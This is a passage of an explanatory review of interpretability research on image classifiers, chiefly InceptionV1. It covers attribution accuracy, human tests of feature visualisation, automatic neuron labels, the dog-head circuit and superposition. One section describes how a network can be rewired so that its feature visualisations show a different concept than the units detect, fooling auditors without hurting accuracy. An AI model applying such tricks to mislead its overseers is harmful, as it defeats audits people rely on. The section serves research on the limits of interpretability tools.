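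The heat maps of positions do not show exactly how the logit would respond to a small change at each position, because the researchers altered the gradients to make the maps easier to read. Gradients at individual positions contain the same patterns that spoil unconstrained synthetic pictures. To remove these patterns, the researchers divided the gradient in each max-pooling block among all the values in proportion to their activations, although only the largest value has any effect in the real network. They also cancelled out the remaining checkerboard pattern.

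### Where a straight line misleads

The attribution formula is exact for units in 5b because InceptionV1 averages each map in that layer and takes a weighted sum, so each logit is a linear function of the activations. But between 4d and the logits, the signal passes through three more layers with ReLUs and through max pooling, so a small change in an ear unit can affect the logit quite differently from removing the unit completely.

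In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) describe two ways the estimate can fail. To illustrate the first with the invented ear unit, suppose the Labrador logit rises by 0.5 for each unit of ear activation until the activation reaches 2, then stops rising. At an activation of 3, the gradient is zero, so the attribution is zero, but removing the unit would lower the logit by 1. For the second, suppose the ear unit has no effect on the logit until its activation reaches 2.8, and the logit rises at the same rate from there. At 3, the attribution is 1.5, but removing the unit would lower the logit by only 0.1.

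Dhamdhere and colleagues propose a measure called conductance that deals with both cases. Their program starts with a black image and gradually brightens it into the photograph. At each stage, it multiplies the change in the unit's activation by the current gradient of the logit, then adds up the products. The results for all the units in a layer sum to the photograph's logit minus the black image's. In the two ear examples, if the activation rises steadily from zero and nothing else affects the result, conductance gives the right answers of 1 and 0.1.

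A deeper difficulty remains when units have an effect only in combination. If an ear unit at 3 and a snout unit at 2 raise the Labrador logit by the product of their activations, the effect is 6. Switching on the ear unit first gives the snout unit all the credit, because the ear unit has no effect alone, and reversing the order gives all the credit to the ear unit. Raising both together in proportion gives each of them 3. Activation times gradient gives each of them 6, a total of 12 for an effect of 6. Attribution is therefore "path-dependent", meaning that a unit's share depends on the route by which the activations rise from zero to their actual values, and nothing in the network makes one route correct.

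Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues raise this objection and acknowledge that many attribution methods had proved unreliable. They reply that the path hardly matters between neighbouring layers, because the relation between them is nearly linear. For layers further apart, they say that attributions from the output to high-level features have been much more consistent in their experience than attributions to pixels, and they don't believe that path dependence dominates the results. The argument for neighbouring layers is sound, but it doesn't cover the link between an ear unit and the Labrador label, because 4d and the logits are not neighbours. For that link, they rely on their experience and give no measurements.

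### Attribution checked against ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues published measurements two months later, also for InceptionV1. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they took the ten units that a given method scored highest, ablated them one at a time, and compared the fall in the top label's logit with the method's score. Activation alone had a correlation of 0.07 with the measured fall, so a strong response is very weak evidence that a unit matters for the label. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for activation times gradient.

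They regard the 0.92 as partly an artefact, because ablating one unit at a time is so similar to what the gradient measures. This is a fair objection if the aim is a general measure of importance. But the similarity is useful for estimating how much of the Labrador logit would be lost by removing one ear unit, and for that purpose the result is reassuring.

Other tests in the paper favoured conductance. Removing units in order of conductance changed the network's top label after an average of 3.7 removals, out of 5,484 units in the nine layers. Dhamdhere and colleagues also used each method to select a few units and trained a simple classifier on those units alone, for four sets of five classes, one of which consisted of dog breeds. With five units, average accuracy across the four sets was 69% for conductance and 57% for activation times gradient. With 20 units, it was 88% and 84%. They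 give no separate score for the dogs, so the test can't show which method is better at finding units that distinguish breeds.

Removing one unit at a time also misses overlap between units, which matters if several ear units can stand in for each other. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) uses a harder test on the convolutional filters of ResNet-50, in which an attribution method has to predict the effect of ablating a previously untested combination of filters. The gradient estimate is one of the baselines.

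In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to features found by a sparse autoencoder in CLIP, a model that scores how well a photograph matches a piece of text. They trained the autoencoder, which had 30,000 features, on the summary token of CLIP's vision transformer, using ImageNet photographs. To check the attributions, they set features to zero in order of their attribution and measured how quickly the score fell. Activation times gradient picked out the influential features better than a popular method that considers only each feature's direction. It did about as well as adding up gradients along a path, with far less computation. Features with high attribution also tended to be easier to interpret. This was a favourable case for the method because the features came from the end of the network, with only a normalisation and a projection left before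 the score.

Results from deeper inside networks are more mixed. In language models, researchers usually estimate the effect of replacing a component's activation with its value for a different input. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares these estimates with direct measurements in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most influential components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the largest and smallest true effects. Most of the error came from the layers after the component rather than the component itself. If this also holds in InceptionV1, the layers from 4e onwards would be the most likely source of error for an ear unit in 4d.

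Zhang and Wang reduce the error by adding a second-order term. If δ is the change in the activation, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, the estimate becomes

Δ ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

In the best case, this cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. In another case, it raised the error from 22% to 47% because the change in activation was too large for the formula. Splitting the change into several smaller steps brought the error down to 18%. The single-step version would not help with InceptionV1's ear units. ReLUs and max pooling make the logit piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and all the error comes from the points where the slope changes. Taking gradients at several points along the change in activation would still work.

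The reliability of the plain estimate also varies across models. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the image generator FLUX.1, the median correlation between predicted and measured influence among hidden features was 0.78 for image features and 0.76 for text features. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested models that control robots from camera images and written commands. In one of them, the estimate had no significant correlation with the measured effects (0.089). For one kind of input change, it predicted the largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

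The errors may be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2, a small language model. The paper uses direct measurements of some components to correct the estimates for the rest. For the Labrador label, a researcher could use attribution to shortlist units in 4d and then ablate each one. The shortlist would need to be fairly long, because the estimates can rank important components too low. One component that Zhang and Wang examined in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was too low by a factor of 4.4.

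## Do synthetic images and automatic labels describe a unit correctly?

Researchers named the floppy-ear units in InceptionV1 after recognising ears in synthetic pictures. If the name is correct, photographs with floppy ears should activate the units more than photographs without them. From 2020 on, researchers in Tübingen tested how well people can make such predictions from synthetic pictures, first in a laboratory and then online with more than two thousand paid participants. Other researchers have used a program instead of a person to label units, and those labels need the same kind of test.

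### Guessing which photograph activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants nine images that activate a unit of InceptionV1 very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. Participants then had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, activates the unit more. Guessing would score 50%. The reference images were synthetic in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others.

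The ten participants in the first experiment scored 82% with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs. Without any reference pictures, they scored close to chance. In a second experiment with the same set-up, 23 people scored 72% and 91%. Participants did worse when they saw only one strongly activating picture, scoring 64% if it was synthetic and 73% if it was a photograph. This is relevant to the floppy-ear units because the semantic dictionary shows one synthetic picture for each unit.

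People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't. Units that the method's inventors had picked as especially clear were slightly easier than randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant. Looking through the results, Borowski and colleagues had the impression that the easy units were those with clear object parts or shapes. If so, ear and snout units are probably easier than average.

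Photographs may have had an unfair advantage as references, since the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply, reasonably, that the pictures are meant to explain how units respond to natural images. But participants can do the task without knowing what causes the response. Someone who has seen nine photographs of beagles on grass will correctly pick the tenth, whether the unit responds to the ears or the grass.

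### Hiding part of the photograph

Synthetic images are supposed to be better at isolating what activates a unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took photographs that strongly activate a unit and covered part of each one with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels, about 16% of the picture. For each photograph, they found the position of the square that lowered the activation most and the position that left it highest. Participants saw these two copies and had to say which one activates the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to ears, for example, should choose the copy with the ear still visible.

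The study recruited 323 people online, and each saw one kind of reference picture or none. Those who saw none were right 60% of the time, and those who saw synthetic pictures were right 68% of the time (67% in one part of the paper). People who saw ordinary photographs, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, were right 66% to 67% of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

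A simple rule, always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden, scored 63%. Synthetic pictures therefore add little to what people can guess from the photograph alone, and they show no clear advantage over other photographs. The size of the square limits this conclusion somewhat, because a square that hides a dog's eye will often hide much of its face too. Someone who has learned from a synthetic picture that only the eye matters therefore can't score higher for knowing it.

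### Newer networks are no easier to read

These results all came from InceptionV1, a fairly small network. A larger network has more units and could have a separate unit for each feature, which might make the units easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by running the first task on nine networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million weights. Some had been trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

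With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on all nine networks. Synthetic pictures helped less on every network where the researchers tried them. The researchers made none for the two vision transformers because that design had no generally accepted method for producing them. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the more recent designs, including the vision transformer, were slightly harder.

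For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task harder by taking the photographs to be judged from around the 99th percentile of the unit's responses, and later from the 95th and 85th, instead of from the very ends of its range. Accuracy dropped sharply at the first step, and with synthetic pictures it fell almost to chance.

Each ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of the photographs, so there is room for ten classes above the 99th percentile. A unit for the ears of one spaniel breed would run out of those spaniels well before that point, and participants would be judging photographs without the feature they had learned to look for. Zimmermann and colleagues considered a similar objection. They found that the distribution of activations has a single smooth peak, with no separate one for the strongest images, and therefore expected units to behave the same way at both levels. A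 smooth distribution makes an abrupt change unlikely, but the response could still shift gradually from spaniel ears to long fur in general. In either case, people learn little from the top nine photographs about how a unit responds to the rest.

### A feather unit that produces a doughnut

A synthetic picture can also be completely wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by altering InceptionV1. They started with two units in its last layer, F for feathers and D for doughnuts, and trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture. Then they combined the three into a new unit, A. With k as a large constant, the wiring amounts to

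B = max(0, D − k · E)

C = max(0, F − k · (1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1. The large constant pushes B to zero, so A equals F, which responds to feathers. For a synthetic picture, E is 0 and C drops to zero, so A equals D, which responds to doughnuts. Feature visualisation starts from random noise, for which E is also 0, so from the first step the program can raise A only by making the picture more like a doughnut. It therefore produces a picture of a doughnut, even though A responds to feathers in photographs.

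Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, so that each class had the synthetic picture of a different class. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E misclassified about one image in 200.

Their second method, which they tried on ResNet-50, needs no classifier. It relies on synthetic pictures usually activating units far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added extra units with a constant negative enough that they output zero for photographs and become active only at these abnormal levels. All 512 units in the altered layer then produced nearly the same synthetic picture, while accuracy stayed exactly the same. This method seems more relevant to ordinary networks than the doughnut, because training on photographs does little to control how a unit behaves at activations that photographs never reach.

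The earlier studies used unaltered networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They generated a synthetic image for each class and compared the activations it caused in each layer with those caused by photographs of that class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Synthetic images scored close to 0 in the first two-thirds of the layers, where the activations for a synthetic cat were about as similar to those for photographs of aeroplanes as to those for photographs of cats. The scores were higher in the last third.

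One study concludes that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, but its evidence does not establish this for an ear unit. The study compared all the activations in a layer. A synthetic picture crowded with ears on no particular background would differ from a photograph in most of those activations, even if the ear unit was responding to the same shape in both. The study also tested only pictures made for whole classes. Still, it shows that a synthetic picture can reach a high score even when the network processes it differently from a photograph, so a recognisable ear in the picture is weaker evidence than it seems that the unit responds to ears in photographs.

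### What the strongest response leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for picture x, and suppose that feature visualisation works perfectly, finding the pictures with the highest and lowest possible activations, f_max and f_min. How well can someone who knows only these two pictures and their activations predict f(x) for a new photograph? Guessing the midpoint every time is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem says that no other way of using the two pictures can guarantee a better result. For any prediction rule g, some network has the same two extreme pictures and

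max |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

where the maximum runs over all possible pictures.

Suppose two units have activations that range from 0 to 1, and both have the same floppy-ear picture as their maximum and the same grey picture as their minimum. One has an activation of 0.9 for teapots and the other 0.1. The pictures are identical for both units, so any single prediction for teapots based on them is wrong by at least 0.4 for one unit. The paper proves that such pictures can't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a photograph's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees exist only for very restricted functions, such as a linear function of a single number.

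The theorem covers networks trained to minimise their errors, but it concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often misleading units occur. People in the Tübingen experiments did better than chance with synthetic pictures, so the pictures carry some information about real units. The argument also applies to a unit's top-activating photographs, since they show only the upper end of its range of activation.

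### Using both kinds of picture

Researchers who use feature visualisation seldom rely on it alone. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that synthetic pictures and photographs make up for each other's weaknesses. Everything in a synthetic picture is there because it raised the activation, so the picture is evidence of what causes the unit to respond. Photographs show whether the unit responds to the same thing in real images and whether it also responds to something else. For example, the photograph of a spoon helped to show that the unit in layer 4a responds to fur texture rather than to dog heads. If all the top photographs contain both a dog and a tennis ball, synthetic pictures could help to show whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball or both.

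The hidden-square experiment included a version of this approach. One group saw five photographs and four synthetic pictures for each unit, and did no better than the groups that saw only one kind. But participants took only about four to nine seconds per question, while a researcher can study a unit for hours and follow up on anything odd. The result therefore suggests that seeing the two kinds of picture side by side doesn't automatically help people, though careful comparison might still help.

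Olah and colleagues also recommend further tests. For a unit that seems to detect dog heads in any pose, they suggest using a 3D model to produce heads at many angles. Geirhos and colleagues agree that researchers should combine methods, and advise using synthetic pictures to form explanations rather than to confirm them. They add that someone trying to mislead an auditor can manipulate a unit's top photographs too.

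### Labels from overlapping areas

Network Dissection, the method behind several of the counts in later networks, avoids the need for a person to interpret pictures. Bau and colleagues assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials in photographs. For each unit, the program enlarges the activation maps to the size of the photographs and marks the areas with the strongest 0.5% of activations. It then compares the marked areas M with the outlined areas L for each concept:

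IoU = (total pixels in both M and L) / (total pixels in M or L or both)

This ratio is called intersection over union. The program adds up the pixels over all the relevant photographs before dividing, then gives the unit the label with the highest score if that score exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a unit responded to whiskers and the dataset had only four photographs of 20,000 pixels each. The top 0.5% would then be 400 pixels. The areas might be as follows.

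| Photograph | Marked pixels | Cat outline | Head outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | 200 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Second cat | 150 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Dog | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| Person, close up | 0 | 0 | 8,000 |

If all the marked pixels lie on the animals' heads, 350 of them are on cats. The union of the marked pixels and the cat outlines is 5,000 + 50 = 5,050 pixels, so the score for "cat" is 350/5,050, or 0.07. For "head", the overlap is 400 pixels and the union is 9,500, which gives 0.04. "Cat" scores higher, so the program reports a cat detector, although the marked pixels cover only 7% of the cats' area. "Head" scores lower because Broden gives human and animal heads the same label, and the unit doesn't respond to the human head. If somebody had outlined the whiskers and they covered 500 pixels, including all 400 marked ones, "whiskers" would have scored 0.8.

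Network Dissection's best match for unit 372 in layer 3b of InceptionV1 is "cat", but the unit appears to respond to whiskers that point left. The unit does tend to respond where there are cats, but the label misidentifies the feature it detects. Broden drops words such as "left" and "top" when it merges labels, so it could not have supplied the direction. Mirroring the cat photographs and seeing whether the response drops would be a simple check.

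Bau and colleagues tested the labels on AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, raters saw the 15 images that drew the strongest responses, with the responding areas highlighted, and judged whether a label described most of them. In layer 5, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In layer 1, the figures were 37% and 82%. But "cat" could easily pass this test for the whisker unit, because the highlighted patches would mostly be on cats.

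### Written descriptions checked on more photographs

Newer methods choose from much longer lists of words or have a language model write a description. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared five such methods on 100 randomly chosen units in ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer. They measured the correlation between each unit's activation and the presence of the described thing across all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, rather than checking whether the description fits the unit's top images. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

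Checking every photograph would have cost about $600 per description, so the raters saw only 90 for each one. The researchers mostly picked photographs that would strongly affect the result, using SigLIP, an image-and-text model, to estimate which ones contained the described thing. They then weighted the raters' answers to correct for this selection.

The raters' mistakes posed another problem because most concepts are rare. About 13% of answers were wrong. Only 50 of the validation photographs belong to the class "king penguin", so a rater who went through the whole set at that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark almost 6,500 others. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the answers with an estimate of how likely the concept was beforehand. If that estimate is 1% and two raters both say yes, the probability that the concept is present is

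(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31

so even two votes in favour leave it more likely than not that the penguin is absent.

The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19. CLIP-Dissect reached 0.16 and the other three about 0.12, including both methods that use language models to write descriptions. A correlation of 0.19 means the description accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the unit's activation. Errors by the raters probably lower these figures somewhat. Linear Explanations may have benefited from using SigLIP, which also helped with the scoring. It still came first when the researchers replaced SigLIP's estimates with 1% for every photograph.

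Oikarinen and colleagues think most methods focus too much on a unit's strongest responses, which makes their descriptions too specific. A unit described as "beagle" might also respond moderately to bassets and spaniels, which the description leaves out. In an automated comparison on ResNet-50, one version of Linear Explanations scored 0.18 with a single label per unit and 0.29 with a weighted list of about four. Methods based on Broden did relatively poorly, probably because its labels lack the animal species that late-layer units in ImageNet models respond to.

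Results can look much better when measured by AUC, the probability that a picture of the described thing activates the unit more than a picture of something else. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to refine descriptions over several rounds, includes examples of units labelled "cocker spaniel", "king penguin" and "terrapin", each with an AUC of 0.99. Even if the penguin unit had the same AUC on the validation photographs, about 500 pictures of other things would activate it more than a typical one of the 50 penguin pictures does.

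Another unit in *LINE* has the label "hen", with an AUC of 0.96 and an activation score of 1.48. Its second-best description, "feather boa", scored 1.36, so the unit is unlikely to be specific to hens. However, the summary description "feathers" scored only 0.26. The unit may respond to dense, fluffy plumage, which neither "hen" nor "feathers" describes well.

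## How InceptionV1 builds dog-head units, and why some also respond to cars

Pictures and labels describe a unit by what activates it. The weights leading into the unit determine which earlier units raise its activation, which lower it, and where in the image each has to respond. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI used these weights to explain how InceptionV1 recognises a dog's head whichever way it faces. They also found units that respond to both animals and cars, which makes the weights much harder to interpret.

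### Reading a weight between two units

A small grid of weights connects a unit in one layer to a unit in the next. In a 5 by 5 convolution, the grid has 25 weights, one for each position around the centre. As in the first layer, the network computes the later unit's activation with a weighted sum and a ReLU, but the inputs are the earlier units' activations instead of pixel values. Suppose an eye unit has an activation of 4 two positions to the left of the centre. If the weight there is 0.5, the eye unit adds 2 to the sum and excites the later unit. If the weight is −0.3, it subtracts 1.2 and inhibits the later unit.

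The layout of the weights in the grid can show what the later unit detects. For example, each large-curve unit in layer 3b gets much of its input from units that respond to smaller curves. The positive weights from a small-curve unit of similar orientation form an arc, with zero or slightly negative weights around it. The large-curve unit therefore responds when short curves line up along that arc. The weights from small-curve units of the opposite orientation are negative along the same arc.

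In many of InceptionV1's connections, a 1 by 1 convolution first combines the earlier units into a smaller number of intermediate units, and a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 convolution then builds the later units from those. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together. If an eye unit feeds an intermediate unit with a weight of 0.5, and the intermediate unit feeds a head unit with a weight of 0.8, the combined weight along that route is 0.4. The published grids are approximations because the network applies a ReLU between the two steps. If other inputs push the intermediate unit below zero, a small change in the eye unit has no effect on the head unit by that route.

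### Left-facing and right-facing heads

The dog-head circuit spans four layers. In three of them, InceptionV1 has two matching sets of units, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. At each step the two sets inhibit each other, so evidence for a left-facing head counts against a right-facing one. The circuit ends in units that take positive input from both sets and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

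A simplified version needs only three units. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head and r the evidence for a right-facing head at the same place in the photograph:

L = ReLU(l − r)

R = ReLU(r − l)

H = L + R

If l is 3 and r is 0, then L is 3, R is 0 and H is 3. If the dog turns around, L and R swap values and H is still 3. If both l and r are 3, they cancel out and H is 0. H behaves somewhat like XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Olah and colleagues see a similar property in the real circuit.

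InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways, so it can detect whether the snout is on the correct side of the eyes before it combines the two cases. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced these pathways, since a simpler unit that responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement would also respond to heads facing both ways. However, that unit would also respond to arrangements that no real dog could have.

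The inhibition doesn't have to be as strong as in the example, because it happens more than once. Suppose each side loses only half of the other side's value at each step. The table gives L and R for three starting points.

| | Left only | Left slightly stronger | Both equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 and 0 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| After one step | 3 and 0 | 2 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| After two steps | 3 and 0 | 1.75 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
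| After three steps | 3 and 0 | 1.75 and 0 | 0.38 and 0.38 |

After two steps, the slightly stronger side has reduced the other to zero. When the evidence is equal, both sides weaken, and H ends at 0.75 instead of 3. These numbers are invented, and *Zoom In* does not give the strength of the real inhibition. The inhibition acts only within the area a grid covers, so two dogs at opposite edges of a photograph would not cancel each other out.

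### Where the head has to be

Some units in the circuit respond to a head with a neck attached. When a dog faces left, its head is to the left of its neck, and the weights let a left-facing head excite the "head with neck" unit only from that side. Suppose one row of the grid of weights from the left-facing head unit is 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. A head with an activation of 5 at the left end of the row adds 2 to the sum, while the same head at the right end adds nothing. For right-facing dogs, the row would be in reverse order.

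The last step, where the two pathways join, also depends on position. Left-facing and right-facing heads excite the final unit from areas that extend in different directions from the centre, which lets the snout fall at the same point in both cases. A left-facing dog's snout is at the left end of its head, so the centre of the head has to be a little to the right of that point, and the opposite is true for a right-facing dog.

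Nine months later, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) showed that the weights from the left-facing heads to the final unit are roughly a mirror image of the weights from the right-facing heads. Mirrored pairs are common in the middle layers of InceptionV1, and they include snout detectors and units that respond to a person beside an animal. Human detectors excite each of these person-and-animal units on one side and inhibit it on the other, while other units, mainly dog detectors, do the reverse.

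The same article describes dog-head units that differ in snout length. These could help distinguish breeds, such as a pug from a greyhound, which a unit that responds to any dog head could not. But the article only shows pictures of the units and does not test them on photographs of different breeds.

*Zoom In* notes that some parts of the head also influence the final head units more directly, without passing through the left-facing and right-facing units. If this direct influence added 2 to H in the simplified version, H would be 2 instead of 0 when both sides were equal. The article does not compare the strength of the direct influence with that of the mirrored pathways, so the pathways could be anything from the main cause of the response to a refinement of it.

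### Evidence for the dog-head unit

*Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence for the curve detectors and describes them as a general toolkit, but only some of them are available for the dog-head unit.

| Evidence | Curve detectors | Dog-head unit for any pose |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic picture | Shows curves | Shows a dog's head, with impossible geometry |
| Photographs | Strongest for good curves, weaker for imperfect ones | Agree with the synthetic picture |
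| Artificial test images | Responses match the expected orientation | Suggested with a 3D model, no result given |
| Turning the photograph | The unit for the next orientation takes over | No equivalent result given |
| Weights leading in | Mostly from smaller curves and lines | From left-facing and right-facing heads |
| Later units that use it | Circles, spirals and curved surfaces | No result given |
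| Weights set by hand | Reproduce much of the behaviour | Weight edits promised |

The weights are valuable evidence because they don't depend on a viewer's impression of a picture. Someone who sees dog heads in the top photographs might miss a second cause of the response, but an unrelated input with large positive weights would be visible in the grids. However, the names for the earlier units, such as "left-facing head", are based on the same kinds of pictures and photographs, so if one of those names is wrong, the account of the circuit is wrong too.

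A researcher could test most of the circuit without analyzing the weights by mirroring photographs of left-facing dogs. The left-facing units should stop responding, the right-facing units should respond instead, and the final unit's response should barely change.

Editing the weights would be a stricter test, because an accurate account of a circuit should predict an edit's effects. Removing the inhibition between the two sides should raise the final unit's response when left-facing and right-facing heads overlap. Removing the direct routes would show how strongly the mirrored pathways alone can activate the final unit. Olah and colleagues promised a later article analysing the circuit in depth, including such edits. Distill, the online journal that published *Zoom In*, lists nine articles in the series. One rebuilds the curve detectors with hand-set weights, but none is devoted to the dog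 heads, so the promised article may never have appeared.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) gives the circuit some independent support. It studies layers 4a to 4e with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. In layer 4b, some of the resulting features respond to animals facing left and others to animals facing right. Both kinds feed a single feature in layer 4c, which feeds three in layer 4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two that seem to be for dogs' legs.

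To trace these connections, Bozoukov took a position where a feature was strongly active, set the layer's activations there to zero, and found the position in the next layer that changed most. Bozoukov then identified the feature whose direction best matched the activations at that second position. Zeroing a position removes everything the layer represents there, including any other features of the animal, so the change may not be due to the chosen feature. The paper also describes the layer 4c feature both as a detector for animal faces and as a detector for animals near the bottom of the image. It reports no inhibition between the left-facing and right-facing features. The result therefore supports the idea that InceptionV1 separates the two orientations and later combines them, but not the details of the dog-head circuit.

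### A unit for cats and cars

The final dog-head unit responds to several views, all of a dog's head. By contrast, unit 55 in layer 4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. They argue that this one detects cats and cars separately, rather than some subtle quality they share, because the synthetic pictures made to activate it contain distinct cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

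The observation predates 2020. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues as the earliest example its authors could find in machine learning, and notes that neuroscientists call the same thing "mixed selectivity".

Polysemantic units make weights much harder to interpret. A positive weight from a snout unit to a dog-head unit is easy to interpret. But if two connected units each respond to five features, the weight between them covers 25 pairs of features and may be useful for only one. A weight from unit 55 to a later unit could exist because of whiskers or because of headlights. Attribution has the same problem. If unit 55 raises the logit for "tiger cat", its contribution alone doesn't show that the network detected a cat.

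*Zoom In* describes how some dog units come to respond to cars. Layer 4c has a unit that detects cars, with positive weights for windows at the top of its grid and for wheels at the bottom. InceptionV1 spreads this unit's signal over several units in the next layer that seem to be mainly dog detectors, rather than passing it on to another car unit.

Since layer 4c already has a separate car unit, the network can tell cars from dogs at that stage. Olah and colleagues conclude that the later mixing is "in some sense, deliberate". They suggest that it saves units, because the network doesn't have to reserve one for cars. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. They call this mixing superposition.

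### Three features in two units

The following example, with invented numbers, stores three features in two units. Unit A responds to long-snouted dogs and unit B to short-snouted dogs. A car activates both. The next layer uses these formulas to separate them:

long snout = ReLU(A − B)

short snout = ReLU(B − A)

car = ReLU(A + B − 4)

| In the photograph | A | B | Long snout | Short snout | Car |
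|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-snouted dog | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Short-snouted dog | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Car | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Long-snouted dog and car | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Both kinds of dog | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each feature is easy to identify when it appears alone, but features that appear at the same place can interfere with each other. When a long-snouted dog and a car appear together, the car signal is three times as strong as for the car alone. Two dogs of different kinds produce a worse error, because both dog signals vanish and the next layer detects a car. A convolutional network partly avoids this interference because a dog on the left and a car on the right activate the units at different positions in their maps. It loses this protection when it averages each map just before computing the logits.

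Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often features appear together. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller case, in which one number stores two features. If the example is applied to dogs and cars, the number is 1 for a dog, −1 for a car and 0 for neither. When both are present, they cancel out and the next layer detects neither.

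Suppose the dog and car features each appear with probability p, independently of each other. Storing both gives an expected squared error of 2p², because both answers are wrong whenever the two features appear together. Storing only the dog, and always answering "no car", gives an error of p. If p is 0.1, the errors are 0.02 and 0.1, so storing both gives one fifth of the error. The errors are equal when p is 0.5, and storing both is worse when p is higher.

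*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) studied this trade-off in small trained networks. When each feature was rarely active, the networks learned to represent more features than they had dimensions. The ReLU is important for this result. Shi and colleagues calculate that, in the one-number example, no linear formula can recover more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, recovery becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer.

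Large layers have much more room for sharing. A layer of n units has only n directions that are exactly perpendicular, but the number of directions that are almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the overlap between d directions of equal length in m dimensions:

largest overlap ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

An overlap of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular. With 5,000 features in 500 units, the bound is 0.04. A related bound gives an average squared overlap of at least 0.0018. If 20 other features are equally active, and their effects are as likely to be positive as negative, the typical interference with any one feature is then √(20 × 0.0018), or about 0.19 of that feature's own signal. If all 5,000 are active, the interference is three times the signal. A layer can therefore store a very large number of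 features if only a few are present at any one position.

These calculations show that superposition could benefit InceptionV1, but not that it does. The toy networks have to reproduce every feature, while InceptionV1 only has to choose the correct class. *Zoom In* also doesn't measure how well later layers recover the car from the dog units.

### Splitting a unit by its inputs

Cats and cars both activate unit 55, but they should do so through different units in the previous layer. A cat photograph would activate it through units for eyes, whiskers or fur, and a car photograph through units for metal or headlights. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to split polysemantic units into "virtual" units with one meaning each.

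They start with the 100 photographs that most strongly activate a unit. For each photograph, they estimate how much every unit i in the previous layer contributed to the activation of unit k:

R_i = a_i · ∂a_k/∂a_i

The method again multiplies activation by gradient, but uses the gradient of another unit instead of the class's logit. This gives each photograph a list of contributions. For unit 55, the contributions from whisker, fur and headlight units might be 2, 1.5 and 0 for one photograph and 0, 0.1 and 3 for another. The k-means algorithm then sorts the lists into a chosen number of groups, usually two, so that the lists within each group are as similar as possible. A new photograph goes into the group whose average is closest to its own list.

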